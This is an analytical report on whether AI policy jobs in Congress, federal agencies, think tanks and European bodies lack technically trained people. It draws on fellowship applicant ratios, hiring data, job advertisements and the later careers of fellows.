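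The task force also described the Tech to Gov job fair, where 32 agencies promoted about 100 roles to 4,500 people in autumn 2023. The Trump administration's US Tech Force, which recruits early-career technologists for two-year terms in agencies, began in December 2025 with 1,000 places. Scott Kupor, the director of OPM, said it had at least 25,000 applicants within about a week (The Blaze, *25,000 Americans apply for just 1,000 jobs at new federal Tech Force*).

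| Programme | Period | Applicants | Places or hires | Applicants per place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechCongress | 2023 | over 200 | about 13 (average class) | over 15 |
| US Tech Force | December 2025 | at least 25,000 | 1,000 | at least 25 |
| Tech to Gov fair | autumn 2023 | 4,500 | about 100 | 45 |
| U.S. Digital Service, AI applicants | 2023–24 | 507 | 8 | 63 |
| U.S. Digital Service, all applicants | 2023–24 | 3,109 | 23 | 135 |

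These ratios count all applicants, qualified or not. A programme with 15 applicants per place can fill its places with qualified people if at least about 7 per cent of applicants are qualified, and one with 25 per place needs at least 4 per cent. None of these programmes has published the share of applicants it considered good enough to hire, so the ratios are compatible with either a surplus or a shortage of qualified applicants.

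The closest evidence on that share comes from Tech Force. Applicants had to pass a technical assessment, a résumé review and a screening interview, and in March 2026 Kupor told Federal News Network (2026) that he hoped "several hundred" had passed all three. Five hundred would be 2 per cent of the first week's applicants and half the number the programme needed. But he was describing an early batch, and OPM kept hiring, so the final pass rate may be higher.

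Applications can also rise for reasons unrelated to the supply of good candidates. The same person may apply to Horizon, TechCongress and Tech Force in one season. Khan notes that applicants now use AI to write large parts of their essays, which makes applying less work. Some people apply because they need a job. Stanford HAI reports that employment among the youngest software developers has fallen since 2024, and hundreds of thousands of people left the federal government in 2025. Both changes could explain much of the tripling in Horizon's applications.

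The ratios make it much less likely that government lacks technologists because they don't want to work there or have never thought of it. Thousands of people are applying, though 80,000 Hours may be right that some of its readers wrongly rule themselves out of policy.

TechCongress's figures are especially useful because applicants compete for places and offices compete for fellows. Open Philanthropy reported that each fellow in 2020 received an average of seven placement offers. The number of fellows therefore depends mostly on how many TechCongress can pay for and how many applicants it thinks are good enough. It hoped to recruit 20 fellows for 2026, according to its *Fellowship Recruitment and Selections*, and Khan reports that it placed 15. If it had the money for 20, the selectors must have struggled to find enough strong candidates or suitable placements, even though they had just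 widened the search to include people who knew about climate, space, criminal justice and digital services. If it didn't have the money, the shortfall isn't evidence about the supply of talent.

### Congress

It is hard to find out how many congressional staff have technical training, because the chambers' public payroll records give names, job titles and pay but not degrees. A proper count would mean looking up thousands of people one by one. The fellowship programmes count their own placements, which gives a rough idea of how many people they add. TechCongress has 15 fellows in Congress in 2026 and AAAS has six in its AI cohort, while the Washington Examiner counted 15 Horizon fellows in congressional offices in autumn 2025. That makes 36, spread over 535 members and dozens of committees. The total includes people who work on biosecurity or have no technical degree, and leaves out technically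 trained staff Congress hired in the ordinary way.

In October 2026, Irwin reported in Transformer, an AI policy publication, that no House member appeared to directly employ anyone who worked only on AI. She worded this cautiously and didn't describe a survey of all the offices. The finding excludes fellows paid by nonprofits, some of whom may work only on AI. It also reflects how offices divide up work rather than what their staff know. A legislative assistant with a master's in machine learning who also handles agriculture wouldn't count, but a lawyer working full-time on AI would.

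Representative Nathaniel Moran's new AI fellow, due to start in January 2027, will work alongside the legislative staffer who already covers AI for him. Moran told Irwin that in every other office, the person assigned to AI also handles other subjects. He has a particular reason to want his own expert. Personal offices get most of their technical knowledge from committee staff, whose briefings they adapt to the member's priorities, and Moran doesn't sit on the committees most relevant to major AI bills. His China Select Committee has staff who focus on technology, but it can't send a bill to the House floor.

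Moran was already active on AI without a dedicated staffer. In June 2026 he introduced a bill that would require leading AI companies to report dangerous capabilities and security breaches, and in July he co-sponsored another that would require them to remain able to shut down their models. An office can evidently work on AI without a specialist, though a specialist might have improved the bills.

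The number of AI staff in members' personal offices is therefore limited by the number of posts. If no House member has a full-time AI job on the payroll, none can be struggling to fill one. A member could create such a job by giving up another post, but apparently none had chosen to before Moran's announcement. Offices readily accept fellows if somebody else pays them, and far more people want to be fellows than the programmes take. Irwin writes that other members are expected to follow Moran. If several of them advertise and can't find anyone suitable, that would be the first good evidence of a shortage of candidates for these offices.

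Committees already employ a few AI experts, and the majority party hires most committee staff. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, so their new chairs will be filling many of these jobs at once. We will then have better evidence of scarcity than we have now, because we can see how quickly they fill the technical jobs and whom they hire. Lenhart's figures suggest that the total number of committee jobs will also limit their hiring.

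### Federal agencies before 2025

Federal agencies provide the best evidence, because the government set a hiring target and reported its progress. The "National AI Talent Surge", launched by Biden's executive order, had produced more than 172 hires by the end of March 2024. The AI and Tech Talent Task Force counted over 150 hired directly by agencies and 22 hired through special technology programmes. The total passed 200 by July, according to Federal News Network's *White House says agencies hired 200 AI experts so far*. In its first year, the surge brought in more than 250 "AI practitioners" (OPM, 2024). The goal was at least 500 by the end of September 2025, so the government was roughly on schedule.

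Not all of the 250 were technically trained in the usual sense. The task force was recruiting for "AI and AI-enabling" roles, which included data scientists and software engineers but also economists, sociologists, privacy lawyers, product managers and recruiters. Writing and enforcing policy was one of the surge's three purposes, along with using AI inside government and supporting research. One of its best-known parts, a 50-person AI Corps at the Department of Homeland Security, was meant to help in areas such as air travel and border security.

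These results are evidence against a general shortage of people. The autumn job fair led to over a hundred hires for roughly a hundred advertised roles. Applications for AI jobs in the first three months of 2024 were double those in similar periods of the previous two years. The AI and Tech Talent Task Force said the government couldn't match private pay for technical staff, but the government still hired a couple of hundred people in a few months. It may have had more trouble hiring senior specialists, whom AI companies pay far more.

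The agencies also reported needing over 350 AI professionals beyond the 500 or so they planned to hire. This is one of the few official numbers that looks like a measure of the shortage, but the agencies had no plans to fill that need. In 2024, the National Science Foundation (NSF) projected that federal agencies would need 730 to 1,100 new AI workers in 2028 if the AI workforce grew by 17.6 per cent over five years, or 2,300 to 3,400 if it doubled. The projection shows how many workers the assumed growth would require, not how many jobs agencies will fund.

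The federal government's usual hiring process did hold agencies back. Sophia Brown-Heidenreich and Horizon's Remco Zwetsloot write in rebuilding.tech's *Reforming Federal Hiring for Tech Policy Talent* that filling a critical technical role often takes six to nine months, compared with weeks at a technology company. They describe the process roughly as follows. Applicants rate their own skills in a questionnaire, and nobody checks the answers. A human resources officer, usually with no background in the subject, then compares each résumé with the job description, which rewards people who copy its wording. After the officer applies the legal preference for military veterans, the hiring manager sees three names. If none is suitable, the manager has to start again. Only 51 per cent of jobs on the government's main recruitment site lead to a hire.

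Trials at the Department of Health and Human Services and the Department of the Interior suggest that qualified people were applying but were screened out before reaching the hiring manager. When experts in the subject assessed the applicants, fewer candidates reached the manager, but the share who were qualified rose from zero to 52 per cent. A manager who repeatedly sees no qualified candidates could therefore wrongly conclude that nobody qualified wants the job. Expert assessment did not slow hiring at Interior, where selection took 16 days instead of 45.

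This makes some of the advisers' evidence look weaker. 80,000 Hours reported in its 2019 guide that senior officials said they struggled to hire people with AI experience. They probably did, but the cause could be that few good people apply or that the hiring process rejects good applicants, and the two would feel much the same to an official. Zwetsloot has an interest in this argument, since fellowships are valuable to agencies partly because they avoid ordinary hiring. Still, his argument counts against the simpler version of the funders' case, because it implies that agencies could hire many more technologists without any fellowship if they assessed applicants sensibly.

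The surge partly supports him. OPM let agencies skip the usual rating and ranking of candidates for AI jobs, and they did so in about 30 per cent of their AI job announcements. But the White House was also pushing hard, and ChatGPT had made the subject fashionable, so it is hard to say how much the rule change contributed.

### The cuts of 2025 and the Tech Force

Bennett's *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden* (TIME, April 2025) reported that most of the more than 200 AI experts hired under Biden had left, according to former officials. TechStory reported that Angelica Quirarte, who had helped recruit about 250 of them, estimated that only about 10 per cent were still in the federal government. That would be about 25 people. This is one recruiter's estimate, made during the upheaval, but nobody seems to have published a better figure.

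The cuts weren't aimed specifically at AI. New federal employees usually serve a probationary period, when they are much easier to dismiss, so rapid cuts would hit the latest recruits hardest. Lawfare reported in February 2025 that the administration planned to dismiss 497 probationary employees at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which housed the AI Safety Institute, then the main federal body for testing advanced models. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lost nearly 40 per cent of its staff in a year, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Across the government, more than 387,000 people had left by March 2026 and about 123,000 had joined, or roughly three departures for every hire.

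The government had recruited technical people with some effort and then let most of them go, so it is hard to describe it as short of technical talent in the ordinary sense. Deirdre Mulligan, who had directed the National AI Initiative Office under Biden, predicted that the experience would make others hesitate to work in government. The response to Tech Force suggests that many early-career technologists were undeterred, at least for jobs paying $150,000 to $200,000, the range MeriTalk gave at the launch. Experienced specialists with good jobs might be harder to persuade.

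The administration was looking for technologists again within a year. It extended Tech Force's application deadline by more than two weeks because of "tremendous interest", according to Nextgov's *Trump’s Tech Force hiring effort extends application deadline* (2026). But the Institute for Law & AI pointed out in *US Tech Force* that OPM would only recruit and assess the candidates, and that the agencies would have to hire them, complete the paperwork and find the money.

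FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) describes slow progress. OPM began offering candidates to agencies around April 2026. By May it had hired roughly 200 people, but only 10 had started work. About 60 had started by June and about 500 by mid-November, against the goal of 1,000 for the first cohort. Kupor said the programme was "going really well", and an OPM spokesperson said it would reach its goal.

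In May, some 190 people had been chosen and were waiting to begin, a delay that a shortage of engineers cannot explain. The Energy Department's chief information officer, Dawn Zimmer, complained that onboarding took too long. Pete Waterman, who runs the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, wrote in a post that the preference for veterans had made Tech Force hiring difficult. He was put on administrative leave for a time over the post. It is less clear why the remaining 500 places were still empty in November. Too few candidates may have passed the screening, or agencies that had just shed staff may not have wanted to pay for new ones.

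Officials and lawmakers have mostly responded by changing how agencies recruit. In August 2026 OPM told agencies to put technology recruiting at the centre of their staffing plans and set a goal for early-career workers to make up at least 33 per cent of outside hires (Newhouse 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*). A House bill from November would give federal technology fellows a faster route to permanent jobs (Newhouse 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*). One of the programmes in Biden's surge, the U.S. Digital Corps, already ended its two-year fellowships with a permanent job.

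Hiring rules have usually been the tightest constraint on agencies' recruitment, but in 2025 it was the administration's decision to cut staff. Pay probably matters more for senior specialists than for the many early-career people who apply. The evidence for these points is stronger for engineers who build systems than for people who write rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security might need only five people who understand both chip design and export law, and could struggle to find them even while 25,000 young technologists apply to work elsewhere in the government.

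### Think tanks

The case that people are scarce is strongest for think tanks and research organisations. They don't have to follow federal hiring rules, and philanthropic money has let many of them grow. Yet CSET's early recruiting and Clarke's interviews both suggest that people with technical depth and a grasp of policy are hard to find.

Technical AI policy has grown a lot in recent years. In 2022, an involved expert estimated that 8 to 15 people worked full-time on technical governance with a focus on especially large-scale risks. In *Day 2 Opening Remarks*, Heim (2025) estimated that 200 or 300 people were at a conference on technical AI policy in Washington, and recalled that the subject had been a niche four or five years earlier. The two figures aren't comparable, since many people attend conferences on subjects they don't work on, but it is clear enough that the field has grown.

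Heim, who was then at the RAND Corporation, still thought there were too few. His example was the reaction to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had trained an impressive model with about 2,000 chips. Some people concluded that computing power no longer mattered and export controls on chips were therefore pointless. Heim considered this badly wrong and thought specialists could have predicted the model. He found few people who could explain quickly and correctly what such news meant for policy. More new entrants wouldn't necessarily fix that, because such judgement comes partly from years of following the subject.

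But he was encouraging engineers to join the field, and he did not say how many jobs were open. Clarke's interviews do not show this either. A think tank can usually create a post only when a funder pays for it, and 3,700 people applied to the Federation of American Scientists, which suggests that junior posts would fill easily. So the main shortage is probably of people for senior research jobs that need both technical depth and knowledge of policy, and of money for most other jobs.

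## How much technical training the jobs need

Think tanks may struggle to find senior researchers who know both AI and policy, but most jobs in AI policy require much less. 80,000 Hours says that people with a bachelor's degree in computer science often find their knowledge highly valued in Washington. Job advertisements are a good way to check how much training the jobs need, because employers have to list specific requirements. But these are only minimums, and where dozens of people apply for each place, the person hired may be much better qualified.

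### What employers ask for

Congress asks for the least technical knowledge. In May 2026, Representative Nanette Barragán used the U.S. House of Representatives' weekly vacancy list, *Member and Committee Openings* (2026), to advertise for a legislative assistant who would mainly cover telecommunications. The job's other subjects included AI, housing, labour and education. She wanted two or three years' experience on Capitol Hill or in relevant policy work. Spanish and ties to southern California were advantages, but she didn't mention a degree or any technical skill.

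So this job requires even less technical training than 80,000 Hours suggests, but a new computer science graduate still wouldn't qualify without policy experience. Fellowships can provide that experience. Horizon accepts fellows without it and funds them for one to two years, so a fellow who stayed for two years would leave with roughly the minimum Barragán would accept.

Committees want more specialised staff, but they also look for policy experience. When Democrats on the House Education and Workforce Committee wanted someone to cover workforce development, they asked for a bachelor's degree in any subject, three to five years' work in the field and familiarity with several named laws. If committees hire for AI in the same way, an expert on export control law may have a better chance than a chip designer.

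The House does hire people for their technical skills, but it hires them to run its own systems. Its *AI Software Engineer* advertisement lists a salary of $160,000 to $170,000, more than twice the $65,000 to $75,000 that Barragán offered. The engineer works in the House's AI Center, which is part of the administrative office that also runs payroll, child care and food services. A programme coordinator there earns at least $84,271.

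Federal agencies ask for more. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the AI Safety Institute, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and evaluates advanced models for the US government. Applicants for one of CAISI's core technical jobs could not use education to qualify, according to NIST's notice, *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026). They needed at least a year of specialised experience in machine learning or software engineering, and those applying at the higher grade also had to have led technical teams. A self-taught programmer with the right experience could therefore apply.

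For a job assessing how well AI models can hack, NIST accepted a bachelor's degree in computer science, or any bachelor's degree with 30 semester hours of mathematics, statistics and computing. The harder requirements to meet were a year's experience of offensive hacking work and a current top-secret clearance with access to especially sensitive intelligence.

CAISI doesn't recruit only technologists. NIST's *Industry Partnerships Manager* (2026) advertised for a social scientist to negotiate agreements with leading AI companies and oversee technical guidelines, at a salary of at least $169,279. NIST recruited for this job under a faster hiring procedure for occupations with a "severe shortage of candidates". Its notices for engineers used the same words, so the phrase is weak evidence that technical people are especially scarce.

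The AI Security Institute is a British government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. For its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* job on model transparency, scientists need hands-on research experience with large language models, and engineers need strong software skills. Both need a record of good work that the institute can inspect, but the advertisement doesn't list a degree as a requirement. The institute's *Strategy & Delivery Adviser* keeps research projects running and briefs officials on the results. The institute is "not looking for a particular CV" for this job. The adviser must be able to follow a study but doesn't need to be a researcher.

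The EU's AI Office enforces the AI Act. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) estimates that the office will have about 40 contract jobs in 2027, if the budget allows, for technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals. The lawyers need a law degree and two or three years' relevant experience. For the technology specialists, the Commission lists ten kinds of expertise but no degree subject. An earlier call, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring*, listed a master's degree in computing, engineering, science or another relevant field and at least a year of technical work.

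| Employer | Job | Degree | Experience or skills | Annual pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. House of Representatives, Rep. Barragán | Legislative assistant | None named | 2–3 years on Capitol Hill or in policy | $65,000–75,000 |
| U.S. House of Representatives, education committee | Professional staff member (not AI) | Bachelor's, any subject | 3–5 years in workforce development | Not given |
| U.S. House of Representatives, AI Center | AI software engineer | Bachelor's | Mid-level | $160,000–170,000 |
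| NIST, CAISI | Member of technical staff | Does not count | At least 1 year in machine learning or software | $121,785–197,200 |
| NIST, CAISI | AI research scientist | Not given | Expertise in evaluation methods | $120,579–195,200 |
| NIST, CAISI | Cyber expert | Computer science bachelor's or equivalent credits | At least 1 year in offensive hacking; top-secret clearance | Not given |
| NIST, CAISI | Standards architect | Computer science bachelor's or equivalent credits | Specialised experience, or a PhD or 3 years' graduate study | Not given |
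| NIST, CAISI | Industry partnerships manager | Social science, or equivalent experience | At least 1 year running major programmes | $169,279–197,200 |
| AI Security Institute | Research engineer or scientist | None named | Work with large language models; track record | £85,000–95,000 |
| AI Security Institute | Strategy and delivery adviser | None named | Able to follow research | £44,620–52,090 |
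| European Commission, AI Office | Technology specialist | No subject named | One or more of ten kinds of expertise | About €53,400–60,400 |
| European Commission, AI Office | Legal officer | Law | 2–3 years in relevant law | About €53,400–60,400 |
| Horizon | Fellow in government or a think tank | None named | No policy experience needed | $78,000–190,000+ |

Only two of the 13 advertisements call for a computer science degree or its equivalent in credits, and none is known to require a doctorate. Jobs that involve building or testing AI systems need the most technical skill, and those closest to legislation need the least. Thirteen advertisements can't represent the whole job market, and only Horizon's covers think tanks.

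*An Overview of Technical AI Governance* (Bucknall, 2025) describes policy as moving from aims and principles through regulation to technical standards, with more need for technical expertise at each step. A legislative assistant mostly works on aims, while a CAISI engineer has to make sure that a test measures what officials think it measures and gives the same result on different hardware.

Bucknall also describes what can go wrong when the early steps lack technical advice. A few years ago, policymakers were enthusiastic about watermarking, which embeds a hidden signal in AI-generated content so that software can identify it. But it wasn't clear that anyone could build a watermark that determined people couldn't remove, and rewording a text might be enough to defeat one. A legislative assistant didn't need a doctorate to learn this, but did need to know to ask whether watermarks could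 be removed.

### A wider meaning of "technologist"

According to Khan, TechCongress originally looked for people with science and engineering backgrounds, but it broadened its definition of "technologist" as technology policy spread into areas such as housing and healthcare. It took journalists, economists and public health researchers, then added its first climate technology fellow in 2025. For 2026, it also looked for people with experience in law or in running programmes.

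For 2027, TechCongress has chosen three areas of focus: climate and energy, government innovation, and science and research. They cover subjects such as permits for energy projects, Medicaid delivery and clinical trial funding. None of the three is specifically about AI, though TechCongress still invites applications from anyone with hands-on experience in technology.

Khan says that congressional offices were "eager" to receive people with these mixed backgrounds. If so, offices may want many kinds of subject expertise, not only machine learning, or they may simply want capable people who cost them nothing, as Lenhart's account of overworked staff suggests. Khan works for the programme and doesn't say how many offices wanted each fellow. TechCongress could help settle the matter by publishing the number of placement offers by background. If journalists receive as many as engineers, technical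 training is probably not what attracts the offices.

### When a strong researcher should stay in research

If, as the advisers claim, a computer science degree is enough for most AI policy jobs, a senior alignment researcher is overqualified for them. The claim that encourages recent graduates to move into policy is therefore a reason for the researcher to stay in research, unless the policy job needs research skill.

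Comparative advantage makes this more precise. Suppose Ana is a senior alignment researcher and Ben is a computer science graduate. The table gives invented values, in the same arbitrary units, for the good each would do in a year.

| | Alignment research | Legislative assistant | Designing government tests of AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100 | 40 | 120 |
| Ben | 30 | 25 | 5 |

Ana is better than Ben at all three jobs. Suppose first that they have to fill the research job and the legislative one. If Ana does research and Ben goes to Congress, the total is 125 (100 + 25). If they swap, it is 70 (40 + 30). Ana would be a better legislative assistant than Ben by 15 units, but she is a better researcher by 70, so she should do the research job.

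With the testing job in place of the legislative one, the total is 105 (100 + 5) if Ana stays in research and Ben designs the tests. It is 150 (120 + 30) if Ana designs the tests and Ben does research. Ana should move to testing, because her advantage over Ben is 115 there and still only 70 in research.

The answer also depends on who would replace Ana in research. Suppose her group could hire Carla, who would be worth 90 there. The group would then lose only 10 units if Ana left, and she would add 15 by taking the legislative job instead of Ben. Moving would be slightly better, ignoring whatever Ben and Carla would otherwise have done. Even if nobody else would take the legislative job, so that Ana would add 40 there, moving would be worthwhile only if her replacement in research was worth more than 60.

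Real researchers can't look these numbers up, and much of the disagreement is about how to compare a research result with a better law. Someone who thinks alignment research is going badly, or that a crucial bill is about to be written, could reasonably put Ana's value in Congress far above 40. But the example does show that before moving, a researcher needs to ask who would do the policy job otherwise and how much worse they would be at it.

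The case for moving a senior researcher depends mostly on the few jobs that need research depth. One is a CAISI job designing tests of biological AI models, where NIST wants candidates for the higher grade to have highly cited publications or to have built influential benchmarks or models. Research depth also matters on the AI Security Institute's transparency team, which studies whether models can tell when they are being tested and whether their written reasoning reflects how they reach an answer. The team also reviews AI companies' safety arguments before the companies release models. The EU's AI Office wants specialists in alignment and interpretability (the study of how models work internally), though its roughly 40 posts will also go to many other kinds of staff.

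In these jobs, a researcher like Ana would also give up much less research than she would working for a senator. 80,000 Hours says that technical governance research requires many of the same skills as AI safety research. Much of the transparency team's work would count as alignment research anywhere else, and the team publishes some of its findings.

Some researchers can help without changing jobs. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* mentions guest researcher arrangements as well as ordinary federal jobs. Bucknall points out that governments can draw on outside experts, as the EU did for its code of practice on general-purpose AI. 80,000 Hours says that one widely read analysis of a technical policy question can quickly earn its author credibility.

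Outside advice has limits because officials usually need more than one conversation. Bucknall gives the example of thresholds based on the computing power used to train a model. Technical experts might propose several ways to count it. Policymakers might then explain that they want to cover only a handful of models, and the experts would have to revise the proposal. A researcher who sends only one memo will miss most of that discussion, but a few hours a month might be enough to take part.

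### The pay cut and the change of work

80,000 Hours says the pay gap between government and AI companies widens with seniority, and official pay scales help to explain why. CAISI's engineers and its partnerships manager have the same maximum salary, $197,200. A hypothetical researcher earning $500,000 at a company would lose at least 60 per cent of their pay by joining CAISI, however senior the post. A less experienced engineer earning $180,000 might lose very little.

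The AI Security Institute, a government body, pays much more for technical depth. It expects most people who join the transparency team to earn £85,000 to £95,000, of which £44,195 is base salary and the rest is a "technical allowance". The allowance brings a researcher's pay to nearly twice the £44,620 to £52,090 that the strategy and delivery adviser earns. The institute has evidently decided that it can't recruit these researchers on ordinary civil service pay. Barragán's office, by contrast, offered nothing extra for technical knowledge.

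A software engineer who moved into AI policy described having to talk to many people, and translate a lot between them, before getting to build anything. The engineer found this hugely worthwhile, but thought it suited people who enjoy explaining things and are willing to learn about the constraints on policymaking. They also warned that powerful people can use technical staff for their own ends, and urged advisers to ask what a tool is for and say what they think will happen if someone uses it.

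That is one person's experience, and people who are happy in policy are probably more likely to recommend it than those who went back to research. 80,000 Hours says that people in some of these jobs may spend more time talking and writing about technical subjects than building things, which some find frustrating and others prefer to full-time engineering. The AI Security Institute says in its advertisement for the strategy and delivery adviser that the job might not suit applicants who want to do research themselves.

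### Whether AI can do the explaining

Advisers base much of their case for modest credentials on the value of people who can explain technical ideas to officials. AI models can now do a lot of this explaining. A legislative assistant can ask a model what a computing threshold means or for a summary of a machine learning paper, and then ask follow-up questions until the answer makes sense. Asked how a company might get around the 2022 chip controls, a current model would probably mention the speed of the connection between chips, though partly because Nvidia's workaround is now so well known.

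Nobody seems to have measured whether this has reduced the need for technical staff in policy offices. Job advertisements show only that employers expect staff to use AI. In April 2026, Representative Lois Frankel wanted a communications director who could use AI tools in their writing, according to the U.S. House of Representatives. The AI Security Institute expects its researchers to supervise AI agents and check the quality of their work, so the tools there add to what a specialist does.

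A fairly simple experiment could test whether an AI model helps legislative staff as much as a computer science graduate does. Researchers could give staff several draft definitions with technical flaws, let half of the staff use the model and the other half consult the graduate, and have specialists judge which group found more flaws. If the two groups did equally well, it would be hard to justify hiring the graduate mainly to explain technical matters.

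Even then, offices might have good reasons to want a person. Somebody has to notice that a question is worth asking, and a model can't easily attend a private negotiation or take responsibility for bad advice. AI companies also have a conflict of interest, because they make the models that staff would be asking about AI regulation. An office that relied on these models could end up depending on the industry for expertise, which is the problem funders hoped fellowships would solve.

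## Where the fellows went afterwards

A fellowship can give a technologist the year or two of policy experience that congressional offices ask for. If it works, former fellows should be able to get policy jobs that no foundation pays for. The published success rates vary from 27 to 100 per cent, mostly because the programmes count different things.

### From fellow to congressional staffer

TechCongress has the strictest measure, because it counts fellows who take full-time jobs in Congress. In December 2025, its *From Fellows to Staffers* reported that 130 fellows had been placed so far. Thirty had become full-time congressional staff and five more were about to, which makes 35 of the 130, or 27 per cent. The 130 may be rounded up, because Khan gives a total of nearly 140 after another 15 fellows started in January 2026. That would put the earlier total just under 125 and raise the share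 only to about 28 per cent.

Whether the 35 still work in Congress is more important. TechCongress says the first 30 moved on to become staffers, which could include someone who joined a senator's staff in 2018 and left in 2020. It also describes all 35 as "serving as staffers", which suggests they still are. Congressional jobs often end when a member retires or loses an election, so it is safer to treat 27 per cent as the share of fellows who ever became staffers. The share working there now is probably lower.

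Five made the move in 2025. Connor Sandagata advises Senator Cynthia Lummis on AI, export controls and permits for data centres. Rahul Hebbar covers export controls on emerging technology for the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Ilona Bodnar is a technical policy adviser to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. The other two are legislative assistants with wider portfolios. Dhruv Kathuria covers labour, trade, consumer protection and emerging technologies for Representative Jan Schakowsky, and Joshua Chavez covers defence technology, cybersecurity, telecommunications and trade for Representative John McGuire.

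David Shorr, who evaluated TechCongress's fellowship programme for the organisation in 2018, wrote that it wanted to prove the value of technical knowledge so that Congress would start hiring for it. The clearest sign of success would be a host office keeping its fellow as permanent staff. This had happened twice by then, in the offices of Senators Ron Wyden and Brian Schatz.

Growth from two jobs to 35 in about seven years is real progress. But an office that hires a former fellow as a legislative assistant may be filling a job it would have filled anyway. Of the five jobs in 2025, only Bodnar's has a title that implies technical knowledge. TechCongress could test its theory by reporting how many of the 35 jobs were new and whether offices looked for another technologist when the first one left.

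TechCongress also told Shorr's readers that it wanted to build leaders who could connect the technology industry with government. A fellow who goes back to a software company may serve that aim quite well, even though the move lowers the 27 per cent figure.

A broader count gives a much higher figure. In June 2025, TechCongress reported that two-thirds of its alumni worked in the public sector and "social impact spaces". In an undated profile on a job site, it made the stronger claim that over two-thirds worked in the public sector. Two-thirds of 130 would be about 87 people, so at least 52 of them would not be congressional staff.

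How Victoria Houed's career is counted depends on the category. She was a software engineer and product manager before her 2020 fellowship, which she spent in Speaker Nancy Pelosi's office. She then worked for Schmidt Futures, Eric Schmidt's philanthropic organisation, and later directed AI policy and strategy for the under secretary for economic affairs. By June 2025 she was working on a way for people to apply for government benefits by text message. All three jobs since the fellowship could count as social impact, but only the second is clearly in the public sector, and none is on congressional staff.

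### How 27, 90 and 100 per cent can all be true

Horizon's figures look far better than TechCongress's, but they answer a different question.

| Programme | Date of figure | What counts as success | Who is counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechCongress | December 2025 | Becoming full-time congressional staff | Everyone placed | 35 of 130 (27%) |
| TechCongress | June 2025 | Working in the public sector or social impact | Alumni | Two-thirds |
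| Horizon, from Founders Pledge | 2023–25 | Staying in policy and public service roles | Fellows who had finished | 100% |
| Horizon | July 2025 | Moving to a full-time role in policy or government | Alumni | More than 90% |
| Horizon | July 2025 | Moving to such a role or to a graduate programme | Alumni | 100% |
| Horizon | July 2026 | Moving to a full-time role in policy or government | Alumni | Over 90% |

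Two of the Horizon figures come from the same advertisement, Horizon Institute for Public Service's *2026 Horizon Fellowship*. The difference between them is the fellows who went to graduate school, including the Pardee RAND Graduate School, which is attached to a think tank. Horizon had about 85 current and former fellows at the time, and the 27 in its 2025 cohort were only just starting. That leaves at most about 58 alumni, so no more than five or six had gone to graduate school.

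Founders Pledge's figure of 100 per cent is older. Its evaluation cites an interview from November 2023 and describes Antony Blinken as secretary of state, so it was probably written between then and January 2025. Horizon had placed over 50 fellows, but the figure covers only those who had finished, and Founders Pledge doesn't say how many had. If only the first 15 had finished, one person leaving for a technology company would have cut the rate to 93 per cent.

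An invented example shows how the same people can produce all the main figures. Suppose 100 people finish a fellowship, and 27 join congressional staff, 25 go to federal agencies, 40 go to think tanks or other policy organisations, and eight go to graduate school. A programme that counts only congressional staff reports 27 per cent. Counting the agencies as well makes it 52 per cent, adding think tanks and other policy organisations makes it 92 per cent, and including the graduate students makes it 100 per cent.

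TechCongress and Horizon also count different fellows. All of TechCongress's fellows start in Congress, while many of Horizon's start in think tanks. A Horizon fellow who is kept on by a think tank raises Horizon's rate, but a TechCongress fellow who joins the same think tank does not count towards TechCongress's 35. TechCongress's total also covers everyone it has placed, whereas Horizon's rate leaves out current fellows.

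Finally, they cover different periods. TechCongress has been placing people for about ten years, but Horizon's first fellows finished in 2023. Horizon counts alumni who "have transitioned" to policy jobs, so someone who took a policy job in 2024 and left it in 2025 would presumably still count. If 92 of the 100 invented fellows took policy jobs and a tenth of those remaining left each year, only 54 would still be in them after five years (92 × 0.9<sup>5</sup>). The programme could still truthfully report that 92 per cent had made the transition.

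In a job advertisement from early 2026, the Horizon Institute for Public Service wrote more cautiously that "a large majority" of alumni stay in policy and public service careers. That is closer to what most people mean by retention, but it doesn't include a number. Horizon can't have a five-year figure for anyone until 2028.

The programmes could make their records comparable by publishing the job each former fellow held one, three and five years after finishing. They would need to include fellows who dropped out and use the same categories, with separate ones for Congress, federal agencies, other governments, think tanks, companies, graduate study and people they couldn't trace. To say anything about technical people in AI policy, they would also have to publish each person's training and whether the job involved AI. Neither programme has placed many more than 150 people, so this would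 not be a large project.

### The 2022 cohort

The 15 people in the programme's first cohort are a useful test because Open Philanthropy published a short biography of each. It is reasonable to count someone as technically trained for AI policy if they have a degree in computer science, machine learning, information security, mathematics or physics, or have held a technical job in one of those fields. Degrees in medicine and public health don't count, though they may be useful in biosecurity.

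| Fellow | Field | Training | Technical for AI? | 2022 placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisa Einstein | AI | Computer science, physics, international policy | Yes | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency |
| Max Katz | AI | Physics PhD; worked at Nvidia | Yes | Senator Martin Heinrich |
| Matt O'Shaughnessy | AI | PhD at a machine learning centre | Yes | Carnegie Endowment |
| Hadrien Pouget | AI | Master's in computer science | Yes | Carnegie Endowment |
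| Siddarth Srinivasan | AI | Finishing a PhD in computer science | Yes | Brookings |
| Michael Yang | AI | Computer science and philosophy | Yes | Center for Democracy and Technology |
| Krystal Jackson | AI | Master's in information security policy and management | Borderline | CSET |
| Di Cooke | AI | International security | No | Center for Strategic and International Studies |
| Joseph Keller | AI | PhD in cognitive science | No | Brookings |
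| Julia Pan | AI | Cognitive science | No | Senate Commerce subcommittee |
| Aurelia Attal-Juncqua | Biosecurity | Microbiology and infectious disease | No | Center for Health Security |
| Shayna Korol | Biosecurity | Health science and policy | No | Nuclear Threat Initiative |
| Jassi Pannu | Biosecurity | Medicine | No | Center for Health Security |
| Jess Rogers | Biosecurity | Law and security studies | No | Pentagon policy office |
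| Katarina Watney | Biosecurity | Public health | No | Department of Health and Human Services |

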